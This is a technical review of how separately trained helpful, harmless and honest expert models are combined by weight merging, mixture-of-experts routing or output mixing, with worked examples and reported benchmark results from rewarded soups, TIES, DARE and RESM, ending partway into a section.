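# Merging separately trained expert models for multi-objective alignment, and what it costs

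## What an expert is and where experts can be combined

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model to meet several standards of behaviour at once. The standards used most often are helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty (HHH). Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic proposed them as a definition of an aligned assistant in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Under this definition, a helpful assistant clearly attempts the user's task, a harmless one refuses to aid in dangerous acts and avoids offensive content, and an honest one gives accurate information with appropriate uncertainty. The researchers expected these standards to conflict and the best behaviour to be a compromise between them.

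A developer can look for that compromise by training a separate model, or part of one, for each objective and then combining the results. Each separately trained model or part is called an expert. Most of the experiments use models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters (also called weights), which are the numbers that training adjusts. Leading companies sell much larger models, and whether the results hold for those is mostly an open question.

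### Why developers train separate experts

Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty can call for different answers to the same question. If someone asks a chatbot how to get past the password on an old office router, the most helpful answer is a list of steps. The most harmless answer withholds the steps, because the router may belong to somebody else. The most honest answer may be that the model has only patchy information about that make of router, so any steps it gave would be guesses. *We Need an Adaptive Interpretation of Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Principles* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about system vulnerabilities as an example of such a conflict, along with medical or legal information that is critical but distressing.

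Developers shape a model's answers by fine-tuning, or further training, a base model that has already learned to predict text. When they fine-tune on examples, they supply prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers.

In fine-tuning on rewards, the model writes its own answers, a scoring function rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores usually come from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, as in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In that paper, models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful responses than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

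Some of the reasons for training experts separately are practical. Data for different objectives often comes from different sources. In *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025) trained a helpfulness expert on 20,000 general instructions with responses, a harmlessness expert on 27,186 safe question-and-answer pairs, and an honesty expert on questions that invite common misconceptions. Separate teams can do this work at different times, and when one dataset changes, only one expert needs retraining. A developer can also reuse someone else's published expert without seeing its training data, and can wait until the experts are combined to decide how much each one counts.

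Training on all the data in one run loses most of these advantages. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, add that data mixing relies heavily on expert knowledge and produces conflicting training signals. Training experts separately only postpones the conflict until they are combined, which can happen in three places.

### In the weights

Merging means combining the weights of several experts into one model of the original size. The usual tool is the task vector. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) computes it by subtracting each weight of the base model from the corresponding weight of the expert. The task vector therefore contains every change that fine-tuning made to the weights. Adding all of it to the base model recovers the expert, and adding half of it gives a model with weights midway between the two.

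Experts with the same base have task vectors of the same length, so a developer can add several at once. Write θ₀ for the weights of the base model, θₖ for those of expert k, and αₖ for the share of expert k's changes to keep. The linear merge is then

θ = θ₀ + Σₖ αₖ(θₖ − θ₀)

This version, with a separate coefficient for each task vector, appears in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025). If the coefficients sum to one, the base model cancels out and the merge is a weighted average of the experts.

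In a toy model with two weights, the base model is (1.0, 2.0), the helpful expert is (1.4, 2.1) and the harmless expert is (0.8, 2.5). The task vectors are (0.4, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.5). With both coefficients at 0.5, the merged model is (1.1, 2.3). With 0.8 for the helpful expert and 0.2 for the harmless one, it is (1.28, 2.18).

Helpfulness training raised the first weight by 0.4 and harmlessness training lowered it by 0.2, so the equal merge raises it by only 0.1. If that weight matters to both objectives, the merged model may be less helpful than the helpful expert and less harmless than the harmless expert. Interference is the loss on one objective caused by combining its expert with another.

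Ilharco and colleagues found little of it in image classification. Models that added two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on average, and the best model that added all eight kept 91.2%. But recognising digits doesn't conflict with recognising traffic signs, whereas a helpful expert and a harmless expert can give opposite answers to the same prompt. In an experiment closer to alignment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted the task vector from the base model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little change in how well the model predicted ordinary text. So a task vector can carry a behaviour as well as a skill, at least in a model of that size.

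Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, list an identical architecture and a common base model as the main conditions for merging. A common base matters because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Two networks that start from different random weights can compute the same function with their units in different positions, so averaging their weights would mix unrelated numbers. Fine-tuning from one base keeps the units in place and the experts' weights close together.

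Closeness matters because of a standard bound that Song and Zheng give for the average of two models. The loss (the error that training tries to reduce) satisfies

loss of the average − mean loss of the two models ≤ (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. This is weaker comfort than it looks for conflicting objectives. On harmlessness data the helpful expert may have a high loss, and the bound only compares the merged model with the mean of the two experts, which can be much worse than the harmless expert alone. Song and Zheng also report that larger models tend to merge with less damage, but nobody yet has a formal explanation of why.

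An expert need not be a full copy of the base model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each chosen weight matrix W and train a small correction to it, so that the layer uses

W + BA

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. This pair is called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. After training, the developer can add BA to W permanently, which leaves the model as fast as before, or store the adapter separately and swap it for another.

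BA is the task vector for the matrix it modifies, so the linear merge applies to adapters too. However, some methods average the A matrices and the B matrices separately, as Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) do in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, and this gives a different result. For two experts at equal weight, separate averaging gives ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂), while the linear merge gives ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). The cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ multiply matrices from different adapters that were never trained together.

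### Inside the layers

A merged model applies the same compromise to every prompt. To vary the mixture with the input, developers combine experts inside the network.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) describes a mixture of experts (MoE) as replacing the single feed-forward network with several parallel ones and using a small router to assign each token to a few of them.

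Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, give a common form of the router. It multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix W_g, which produces one score per expert. Top-k routing keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest. A function called softmax turns the surviving scores into positive weights G(x)ᵢ that sum to one, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of what the chosen experts Eᵢ compute:

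y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x), with G(x) = Softmax(TopK(x · W_g))

If three experts score 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0 and k is 2, the first gets a weight of 0.73, the second gets 0.27, and the third is not used for that token. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so each token passes through about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters, though all 47 billion must be kept in memory. The model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) scores experts with a sigmoid function instead of softmax and also sends every token through one shared expert.

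The word "expert" is misleading in ordinary MoE models. Mixtral's developers trained its eight networks together without assigning each a subject. Jiang and colleagues found that the model used its experts in nearly the same pattern for biology abstracts as for philosophy papers. The regularities they did see had more to do with syntax, such as indentation in code. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) likewise reports diffuse routing under ordinary training, and a clear match between tasks and experts only after adding a training term that rewards such a match.

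Developers who want a harmlessness expert inside an MoE therefore tend to train it first and assemble the network afterwards. *MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025) provides software for this. One of its recipes copies the feed-forward networks of several fine-tuned models into a new MoE layer, averages their attention weights and most of their other parameters, and adds an untrained router. Training only the router takes little compute, but the model performs somewhat worse than if the whole network were trained. The averaged part of the model is still a weight merge, so it is exposed to the same interference.

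A router can also mix low-rank adapters. The formula is then close to the linear merge, except that the coefficients change with the input.

### At the output

A system can also keep the experts as separate models and combine their predictions. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Each expert reads the same text and produces its own probabilities, and the system chooses the next token from their weighted average. In the router example, the helpful expert might give "First" a probability of 0.6 as the opening word, and the harmless expert might give it 0.1. The average is 0.35 with equal weights, or 0.20 with a weight of 0.2 on the helpful expert and 0.8 on the harmless one.

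Since the weights don't change, the experts need to share a vocabulary but not a base model. However, every expert has to run for every token.

Lotfi and colleagues compared combining experts in all three places, using ten adapters for Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 256 language tasks. Mixing the outputs gave a lower error than merging, and input-dependent routing between the adapters gave the lowest error. The tasks had target answers, and one adapter is usually the natural choice for such tasks. The router-password prompt has no target answer, so the ranking may not carry over to alignment.

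### Preference weights and the Pareto frontier

Preference weights are numbers that sum to one and specify how much each objective should count, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. Many methods use them directly as the merge coefficients αₖ. This is convenient, but raising the helpfulness coefficient from 0.5 to 0.8 is not guaranteed to make the merged model proportionally more helpful.

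Researchers compare models on several objectives using the Pareto frontier, the set of models that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. For example, in *H3Fusion*, Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 once for each HHH objective. They measured helpfulness by win rate, the share of answers that a judge model prefers to a reference model's. They measured harmlessness by flagged rate, the share of answers that a moderation model marks unsafe, so a lower rate is better.

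| Model | Win rate (%) | Flagged rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.79 | 42.00 |
| Helpful expert | 66.52 | 46.00 |
| Harmless expert | 59.86 | 33.00 |
| Honest expert | 6.80 | 3.20 |

The harmless expert beats the base model on both measures, so the base model is not on the frontier. All three experts are on the frontier because none of them beats another on both measures.

Preference weights then determine which model ranks first. If each model's score is the weighted average of its win rate, which measures helpfulness, and its share of unflagged answers, the helpful expert ranks first with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the harmless expert with equal weights, and the honest expert with 0.2 on helpfulness. The honest expert would be a poor assistant, since its answers were safe largely because they contained so little. Tekin and colleagues report that it answered "I have no comment"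 when asked for help with handwriting.

### What a combination has to beat

The simplest alternative to combining experts is to train one model on all the data together. Tekin and colleagues' model trained this way on their three datasets had a win rate of 72.00% and a flagged rate of 31.6%. It beat the helpful and harmless experts on both measures, which removes them from the frontier. On Lotfi and colleagues' language tasks, however, an equal mixture of outputs beat a single adapter trained on all the data. Therefore, even when a combined model outperforms its own experts, this alone does not establish that separate training was worthwhile.

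The alternative to merging is to train a separate model for each preference setting. The developer fixes the preference weights before training, then trains the model on the weighted sum of the rewards. Researchers often treat the resulting frontier as the target for methods that need less training. With weights in steps of 0.1, this approach takes 11 training runs for two objectives and 66 for three. Merging needs only three experts for three objectives, and the developer can then try any setting without further training.

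## Rewarded soups: averaging models trained on different rewards

Early work on merging mostly used models trained on examples with known answers. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) instead merged models trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards. Many later methods for merging aligned models build on their method or use it as a baseline. The name comes from model soups, an older technique that averages several models trained for the same objective with different training settings to produce one better model. Rewarded soups are meant to produce a range of models that balance the rewards differently.

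### The procedure

The developer starts with a language model that already follows instructions and makes one copy for each reward. Reinforcement learning then trains each copy on its own reward, using the same settings in every run. This gives N experts for N rewards, which the developer combines in a linear merge:

θ = Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1

The developer chooses the coefficients after training. The easiest method is to set them equal to the preference weights. The developer can also try several sets of coefficients, score each merged model's answers to validation prompts, and keep the best model. In an image-captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues found that both methods came close to the best merge available. The second method takes some computing time because each merged model has to generate answers, but it needs no further training.

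A soup takes one training run per reward, while training on a weighted sum of the rewards takes a new run for every preference setting. When Rame and colleagues averaged performance over all possible preferences between two rewards, weighted-sum training needed many more than two runs to match a soup made from two runs.

### Linear mode connectivity

Equally averaging the weights of two independently trained networks often produces a network that performs far worse than either. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if performance holds up along the whole straight line between their weights. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), researchers commonly see this when the networks shared the early part of their training, or when the units of one network are reordered to match the other.

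Merging tends to work for language models partly because experts with the same base model share nearly all of their training. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) suggests that it also helps that language models have more weights than they need, but adds that this doesn't guarantee that any two fine-tuned models will merge safely.

Rame and colleagues extended the idea to several rewards. They hypothesised that for every reward Rₖ and every choice of coefficients,

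Rₖ(Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ λᵢRₖ(θᵢ)

Suppose the helpful expert scores 10 for helpfulness and the harmless expert scores 4. Under the hypothesis, a model that averages their weights equally would score at least 7. On a graph with one reward on each axis, the merged models would all lie on or above the straight line between the two experts.

The second, stronger hypothesis is that the merged models form the Pareto frontier of everything the same training procedure could produce. A merge that scores 7 on both rewards might satisfy the first hypothesis and still fail the second, if weighted-reward training could reach 9 on both.

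Later tests of connectivity have had mixed results. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test on 18 models, each trained twice on the same behaviour with different random seeds. The worst point on the line between the two versions kept a median of 98% of the gain from training. This is an easier case than multi-objective alignment, since both versions had the same training objective.

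*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) interpolates between the weights of models trained on mathematics by different methods. The error changed smoothly between some pairs, but it rose sharply past the midpoint between a model trained with RIFT and one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The size of that rise is uncertain because the error measure also penalised the DPO model for writing longer solutions.

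Pre-training also seems to matter. In *LEMUR* (2026), two controllers for a simulated cheetah started from the same initial weights but had no pre-training. Averaging them gave no adequate compromise, even though their objectives were quite similar, with preference weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for one and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other.

### What the theory guarantees

Rame and colleagues proved that merging is optimal, or close to it, in a simplified setting. In the simplest version, each reward is highest at its own expert and falls with the squared distance from it:

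Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²

Here ηᵢ is how steeply reward i falls. For any preference weights μᵢ, the best model is a merge of the experts with coefficients proportional to μᵢηᵢ. If the preference weights are equal and the second reward falls three times as steeply as the first, the best coefficients are 0.25 and 0.75. Even in this ideal case, using the preference weights as the coefficients is optimal only when the rewards fall equally steeply.

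The second version covers two rewards and allows each to be steeper in some weights than in others. Every weight in the network then has its own ideal coefficient, and a merge that uses the same coefficient everywhere has to compromise. The size of the loss depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness in any single weight. Suppose each expert scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, and the two rewards count equally. The best merge scores 0.75, and the bound on how much better any other model could do simplifies to

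¼ × ((M − 1)/(M + 1))²

This is 0 when M is 1, about 0.03 when M is 2, and about 0.17 when M is 10. It approaches 0.25 as M grows. At 0.25, some model could satisfy both rewards completely while the best merge reached only 0.75.

The proof also assumes that each weight affects the reward independently of the others, that each expert has reached the maximum of its own reward, and that the user's preference is a weighted sum of the rewards used in training. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, and only while the experts stay close together. Researchers who mix experts' outputs have since proved that weight averaging can miss the optimum in more general settings.

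### The language experiments

The language experiments used LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset. For each reward, Rame and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each answer was only 16 to 32 tokens long.

Two of the tasks were summarising Reuters news articles and Reddit posts. One reward model scored how complete a summary was, and the other scored how faithful it was to the original. In both tasks, the merged models lay above the straight line between the two experts, as the first hypothesis predicts.

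For these two tasks, Rame and colleagues also trained models on several different weightings of the rewards, which gave them a second frontier to compare with the soup's. They measured the area between each frontier and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. The soup did a little worse than weighted-reward training on Reuters articles (0.367 versus 0.340) and a little better on Reddit posts (1.176 versus 1.186), with far fewer training runs. Merging still worked when they doubled the length of training on the news task.

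The remaining language tasks were answering technical questions, writing movie reviews and replying as an assistant. For these, the only weighted-reward model was trained on the plain average of two rewards, and the soup's frontier passed roughly through that model's scores. The assistant prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but the reward models all scored whether an answer was adequate and differed only in their architecture and training. The experiment therefore shows that a soup can average several similar rewards, but it provides little evidence about trading helpfulness against harmlessness.

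Rame and colleagues found broadly similar results in image captioning, image generation, locating objects and answering questions about pictures, and teaching a simulated humanoid to walk. These experiments also gave the first signs that conflicting rewards are a problem for soups. The more similar two rewards were, the better the soup did compared with weighted-reward training. In captioning, training on the METEOR metric made the other metrics worse, and weighted-reward training beat the soup when METEOR was one of the two rewards. Rame and colleagues accepted that fully opposed rewards would probably give less favourable results, because they push the experts further apart.

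### Personalized Soups

A few months later, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied the same idea to preferences that contradict each other. They chose three pairs:

- **Expertise:** an answer that a primary-school pupil could follow, or one that only a PhD student in the field could follow.
- **Length:** a concise answer, or one with all the background information.
- **Style:** a friendly and funny answer, or an unfriendly one.

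Jang and colleagues trained one expert for each of six preferences, grouped into three pairs. A user picks one preference from each pair, and the system averages the three matching experts, so six experts cover 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. When they added a sassy style and a sarcastic one to one of the pairs, they had to train only two more experts to cover 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations.

This design merges experts trained on preferences that can conflict, since a concise answer has little room for jokes, but it never merges experts trained on opposite preferences, such as friendly and unfriendly. A developer who wants a model to be both helpful and harmless can't avoid the conflict between those goals by choosing only one.

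The base model was Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. A larger model wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4 chose the answer in each pair that better matched a given preference. Jang and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to train the experts with PPO.

The main baseline was a single model trained on all eight preference combinations, with the user's three preferences in its prompt and the average of three reward scores as its reward. For each of the 50 test prompts under each of the eight combinations, GPT-4 compared two methods' answers on each of the three preferences, and the method that did better overall won. Twenty-four crowdworkers made a smaller set of comparisons. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five, excluding ties.

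| Method | GPT-4 as judge (%) | Human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged experts | 55.23 | 55.29 |
| One model trained on all combinations | 52.49 | 58.70 |
| Fine-tuning on answers GPT-4 preferred | 52.99 | 52.20 |
| Base model with preferences in the prompt | 51.68 | 44.74 |
| Base model without preferences | 44.04 | 42.36 |
| Ordinary training on general preferences | 43.57 | 46.71 |

GPT-4 and the human judges disagreed about which method was best. The merged experts beat the single model in 53.04% of GPT-4's decided comparisons but only 43.79% of the human ones. Neither result is far from even, and chance could easily produce GPT-4's split of 174 wins, 154 losses and 72 ties. Jang and colleagues also used the 50 test prompts to choose which version of each trained model to keep, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. With 16 combinations, GPT-4 preferred the merged experts in 59.06%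 of decided comparisons.

When GPT-4 judged which answer was better in general, ignoring the user's preferences, the model given ordinary training on general preferences did best. The merged experts, which were personalised, did only about as well as the untrained base model.

### Soups of different alignment methods

In both 2023 papers, the experts had different rewards but the same training algorithm. Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, instead varied the algorithm. They trained a Polish model with 12 billion parameters on one set of more than 20,000 human preference judgements, using three methods. DPO learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. KTO can learn from single answers marked good or bad. ORPO combines a preference term with ordinary fine-tuning on the better answers.

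The researchers merged the models in pairs and used Llama 3.1 70B to compare each model's answers to 181 prompts with human-written ones. A model's score was the share of its answers rated at least as good as the human ones. Equal-weight linear merges of models trained with different methods scored below the average of their two source models, by a mean of 0.8 percentage points on safety, 6.5 on conciseness and 11.7 on proactivity.

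In Motyka and colleagues' tests of mixed soups, the ORPO–KTO merge matched its sources on average across all measures, but the two merges that included DPO lost about 5 points each. On proactivity, the DPO–KTO merge lost 22 points. They still concluded that mixed soups perform well and no worse than soups made with a single method.

The researchers also tried spherical interpolation, which corrects for the way averaging shortens task vectors. If two task vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their average is only about 71% as long, so the merged model ends up closer to the base model than either source model is. In that case, spherical interpolation restores the length by giving each vector a coefficient of about 0.71 instead of 0.5. Applying it to every weight produced models that didn't work at all, but they worked once the researchers went back to linear averaging for the normalisation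 layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. The spherical ORPO–KTO merge then did better overall than either of its source models.

The steady safety score is encouraging, but training for all three methods used the same safety judgements, so no merge combined an expert that had learned to refuse with one that had learned to comply.

### What later tests found

Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, showed that rewarded soups and weighted-reward training are two ends of one scale. Suppose all the experts start a training step from the same weights ρ, each takes one step of size s up the slope of its own reward, and the developer merges them immediately. The result is

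Σᵢ wᵢ(ρ + s∇Rᵢ) = ρ + s∇(Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ)

which is one step of training on the weighted reward. Merging after every step is therefore weighted-reward training, and merging once at the end is a rewarded soup. A developer can also merge at intervals, restarting all the experts from the merged model each time so that they never drift far apart.

Ghari and colleagues compared weighted-reward training, a rewarded soup, and merging at intervals during training on Reddit summaries, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and three equally weighted rewards. Weighted-reward training scored 0.4525, the soup scored 0.4732, and merging every 40 steps of a 160-step run scored 0.4849. The comparison favored the two merging methods somewhat, because the researchers tried seven sets of merge coefficients and kept the best. Merging at intervals also did best at designing molecules and DNA sequences. It is less convenient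 than a soup, however, because the experts have to train in step with each other. *Bone Soups* (2025), which trains each expert on a mixture of rewards, also reports better results than rewarded soups on Reddit summaries.

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) provides a much harder test. It used four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and one of its tasks set helpfulness directly against harmlessness. Its method, LambdaMix, has one low-rank adapter per objective and combines them using the preference weights, as a soup of adapters does, but it trains the adapters jointly. At each update, LambdaMix draws a set of preference weights, generates answers with the adapters mixed in those proportions, and weights the rewards in the same proportions, so the adapters learn from answers they produced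 together.

The researchers compared LambdaMix with several ways of merging separately trained adapters, including the linear merge. They measured the area covered by each method's frontier, where larger is better. LambdaMix covered more area than every merging method on all four models, both for helpfulness against harmlessness and for solving maths problems while following formatting instructions. On the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models, for every merge they tested on helpfulness and harmlessness, some LambdaMix setting was better on both objectives. The linear merge came closer to LambdaMix on a third task, rewriting comments to reveal less about their writers, and was competitive at some settings on the 9-billion-parameter model.

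LambdaMix also needed less training. For two objectives, it took one run and 32,000 generated answers, compared with two runs and 64,000 answers for a soup. Five models trained at fixed preferences took 160,000 answers. The main argument for rewarded soups in 2023 was that they approached the quality of weighted-reward training with a fraction of the compute. If a developer has all the rewards at the start, joint training now gives better results with less compute. Soups keep an advantage when the experts already exist or objectives are added at different times, because each new objective takes only one more expert. Even then, the developer has to check every merge, since one objective can dominate the others.

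## Merging helpful, honest and harmless models against training on mixed data

Yang and colleagues compared merging separately trained models with training one model on mixed data, judging both on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They reported that the best merges beat the best data mixes, but much of that lead comes from a single benchmark, which tests how often a model refuses harmless requests.

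### The experiment

The base models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which already followed instructions. Yang and colleagues sorted ten public preference datasets into five groups, according to what the judges had rated:

- **Helpfulness:** four datasets, including HelpSteer.
- **Honesty:** Truthy-DPO and GRATH.
- **Harmlessness:** UltraSafety.
- **Helpfulness and honesty:** UltraFeedback.
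- **Helpfulness and harmlessness:** PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar.

For each base model, they trained one expert per group, updating all the weights with DPO for one pass through the data. Each merge therefore combined five experts, two of which already covered two objectives.

They also trained single models on mixtures of the ten datasets, choosing the mixture in three ways. The simplest was to fix the ratio of honesty and harmlessness data to helpfulness data by hand, at 1:5, 1:10 or 1:20. The second was to score the examples with a reward model, ArmoRM, and select the best. The third was to filter out conflicting examples using Hummer, a measure of how much preference datasets conflict.

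Against these mixes, the researchers tested 13 merging rules that need no further training, including one of their own.

The helpfulness score was the average of eight benchmarks, mostly in maths, science, general knowledge and coding. MT-Bench, the only test of open-ended conversation, is scored out of 10 and the others out of 100, so it hardly affected the average. The honesty score was the share of 500 HaluEval-Wild prompts that the model answered without making things up, as judged by GPT-4.

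The harmlessness score averaged two benchmarks. SaladBench measures the share of safe answers to 1,817 prompts. OR-Bench measures the share of 1,319 dangerous-looking but harmless prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. Refusing more often can therefore raise the first score but lower the second. The overall result was the average percentage gain over the base model across the three objectives.

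### How merging rules handle conflicting changes

Suppose helpfulness training raised a weight by 0.8 and harmlessness training lowered it by 0.6. (Real changes are far smaller.) An equal average raises the weight by only 0.1. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified opposite signs as one of two main causes of interference. The other is dilution. If harmlessness training had barely touched the weight, averaging would still cut the helpful expert's change from 0.8 to about 0.4. Their rule, TIES, has three steps:

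1. **Trim:** in each task vector, keep only the largest changes, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign:** for each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. **Merge:** average only the changes that have this sign, ignoring the zeros.

If both changes in the example survive trimming, they add up to +0.2. The elected sign is positive, so TIES discards the harmless expert's change and raises the weight by the full 0.8. Adding an honest expert that lowered the weight by 0.3 would bring the total to −0.1. TIES would then discard the helpful expert's change and lower the weight by 0.45, the average of 0.6 and 0.3.

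Trimming has good support, since keeping only the largest 20% of changes across eleven task-specific models gave about the same performance as keeping all of them. The election is harder to justify for alignment because it depends only on the size of the changes. An expert whose training moved the weights further will prevail in more conflicts, and nothing protects a small change that prevents dangerous answers.

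TIES fell well short of training on mixed data even on ordinary language tasks. With T5-Large, which has under a billion parameters, TIES averaged 76.9, compared with 73.3 for a linear merge and 88.1 for one model trained on all the tasks.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, proposed dropping changes at random. Their method, DARE, sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p. If p is 0.5, the two changes in the example become +1.6 and −1.2 when they survive. Averaging the experts then has four equally likely results:

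| Surviving changes | Change to the merged weight |
|---|---|
| Both | +0.2 |
| Helpful expert's only | +0.8 |
| Harmless expert's only | −0.6 |
| Neither | 0 |

The mean is +0.1, the same as in plain averaging, so DARE doesn't favour either objective. It does make direct collisions rarer, because with p at 0.9, both changes survive in only 1% of weights. Each layer adds up the effects of thousands of weights, so the random gains and losses largely cancel and the layer's output stays about the same.

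DARE drops most of the changes that training makes to a model's weights, and it works only while those changes are small. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually changed weights by less than 0.002, and they could then drop 90% or even 99% of the changes. In models that had gone through further pre-training, the changes reached about 0.03 and DARE failed.

TIES and DARE both treat a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers. Methods based on singular value decomposition work with the whole matrix, writing an expert's changes to it as a sum of simple patterns:

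ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern responds to one direction v in the layer's input and adds to the output along one direction u, with strength σ, the singular value. When patterns from two experts have overlapping input directions, an input that activates one pattern also partly activates the other.

Task singular vector merging (TSVM) keeps only each expert's strongest patterns, turns their directions as little as possible until they are all at right angles to each other, and then adds the patterns together. For example, two directions 60 degrees apart would each turn by 15 degrees. This turning distorts the patterns, most of all where the experts overlap. The effect on the weight with changes of +0.8 and −0.6 would depend on the rest of the matrix.

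Yang and colleagues' own rule, RESM, modifies TSVM in two ways. One is to weight the experts differently in each layer. RESM picks out the changes that are more than three standard deviations above the average size for their row, and weights each expert by its share of their total. If these outliers add up to 6 for the helpful expert and 2 for the harmless one, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The researchers say this filters out noise from the preference data. They also write that experts with larger outliers get smaller weights, but their formula gives those experts larger weights.

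The other modification varies how many patterns each layer keeps. For a layer of width d, the number is d(0.2 + 0.6Ω), where Ω is the share of changes smaller than 0.1. If the changes are as small as those Yu and colleagues measured, Ω is close to 1 in every layer, and RESM keeps about 80% of the patterns in each.

### Merging against mixing

The table shows the overall gains that Yang and colleagues reported for the three data mixes and seven of the merging rules.

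| Method | Gain on Llama (%) | Gain on Mistral (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mix with a fixed ratio | 3.85 | 0.18 |
| Mix chosen with ArmoRM | 7.68 | 1.21 |
| Mix chosen with Hummer | 10.16 | 1.53 |
| Weight average | 7.39 | 0.04 |
| Linear merge (task arithmetic) | 2.83 | 0.60 |
| TIES | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| DARE | 6.16 | 0.56 |
| DARE with TIES | 5.10 | 1.58 |
| TSVM | 13.00 | 2.45 |
| RESM | 14.97 | 3.36 |

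On each base model, only four of the 13 merging rules beat the best data mix, and only TSVM and RESM did so on both. RESM beat the best mix by 4.8 percentage points on Llama and 1.8 on Mistral. The Llama comparison may understate how well merging did, because the Hummer mix's individual benchmark scores work out to a gain of about 8.8%, not the reported 10.16%. Seven rules beat the lower figure.

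The separate scores are less favourable to merging. The helpfulness averages below come from the individual benchmark scores.

| Score | Llama base | Hummer mix | RESM | Mistral base | Hummer mix | RESM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 58.79 | 60.05 | 59.66 | 41.70 | 42.50 | 43.15 |
| Honesty | 53.50 | 55.60 | 58.20 | 62.17 | 62.05 | 61.50 |
| Safe answers (SaladBench) | 91.16 | 92.10 | 89.92 | 78.07 | 81.85 | 84.25 |
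| Harmless prompts answered (OR-Bench) | 26.97 | 50.11 | 69.27 | 74.68 | 75.28 | 80.25 |

On Llama, all of RESM's gain in harmlessness came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Its answers were slightly less safe than the base model's. The model trained on mixed data gave slightly safer answers than the base model and was more helpful than RESM. Yang and colleagues acknowledge RESM's weakness in helpfulness. They suggest that nearly all preference datasets reward helpfulness to some extent, so the experts can conflict over different parts of it, such as coding and common sense.

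RESM's lead in honesty on Llama is 13 of the 500 questions, or 2.6 points, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The Mistral result is better evidence for merging, because RESM beat the model trained on mixed data in helpfulness, safety and avoiding needless refusals, and trailed it by only about three questions in honesty.

OR-Bench has so much influence because Llama starts at only 27%, which leaves room for very large percentage gains. Another experiment compared merging with training on three of the data groups one after another. One linear merge gained 12.52% overall on Llama, although helpfulness and honesty both fell by more than 3% and the share of safe answers dropped from 91.16% to 86.07%. It scored well because it answered 84.97% of the OR-Bench prompts.

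Training on the three groups in sequence gained 12.21% on Llama, more than any of the data mixes, for the same reason. RESM gained 14.56% there. On Mistral, sequential training gained only 0.35%, and RESM gained 2.83%.

### How the objectives affected each other

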